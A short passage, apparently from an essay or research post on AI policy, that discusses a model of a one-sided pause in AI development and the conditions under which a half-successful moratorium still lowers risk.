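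Gan's one-sided pause is a half-successful moratorium of this kind, and in his main case it still cuts the risk from 80% to 29%. The risk falls because the leader restarts just before the follower catches up, and because finishing first ends the danger. If the leader waits too long, or if its success doesn't protect anyone from the follower, there is much more reason to fear a half-successful moratorium.
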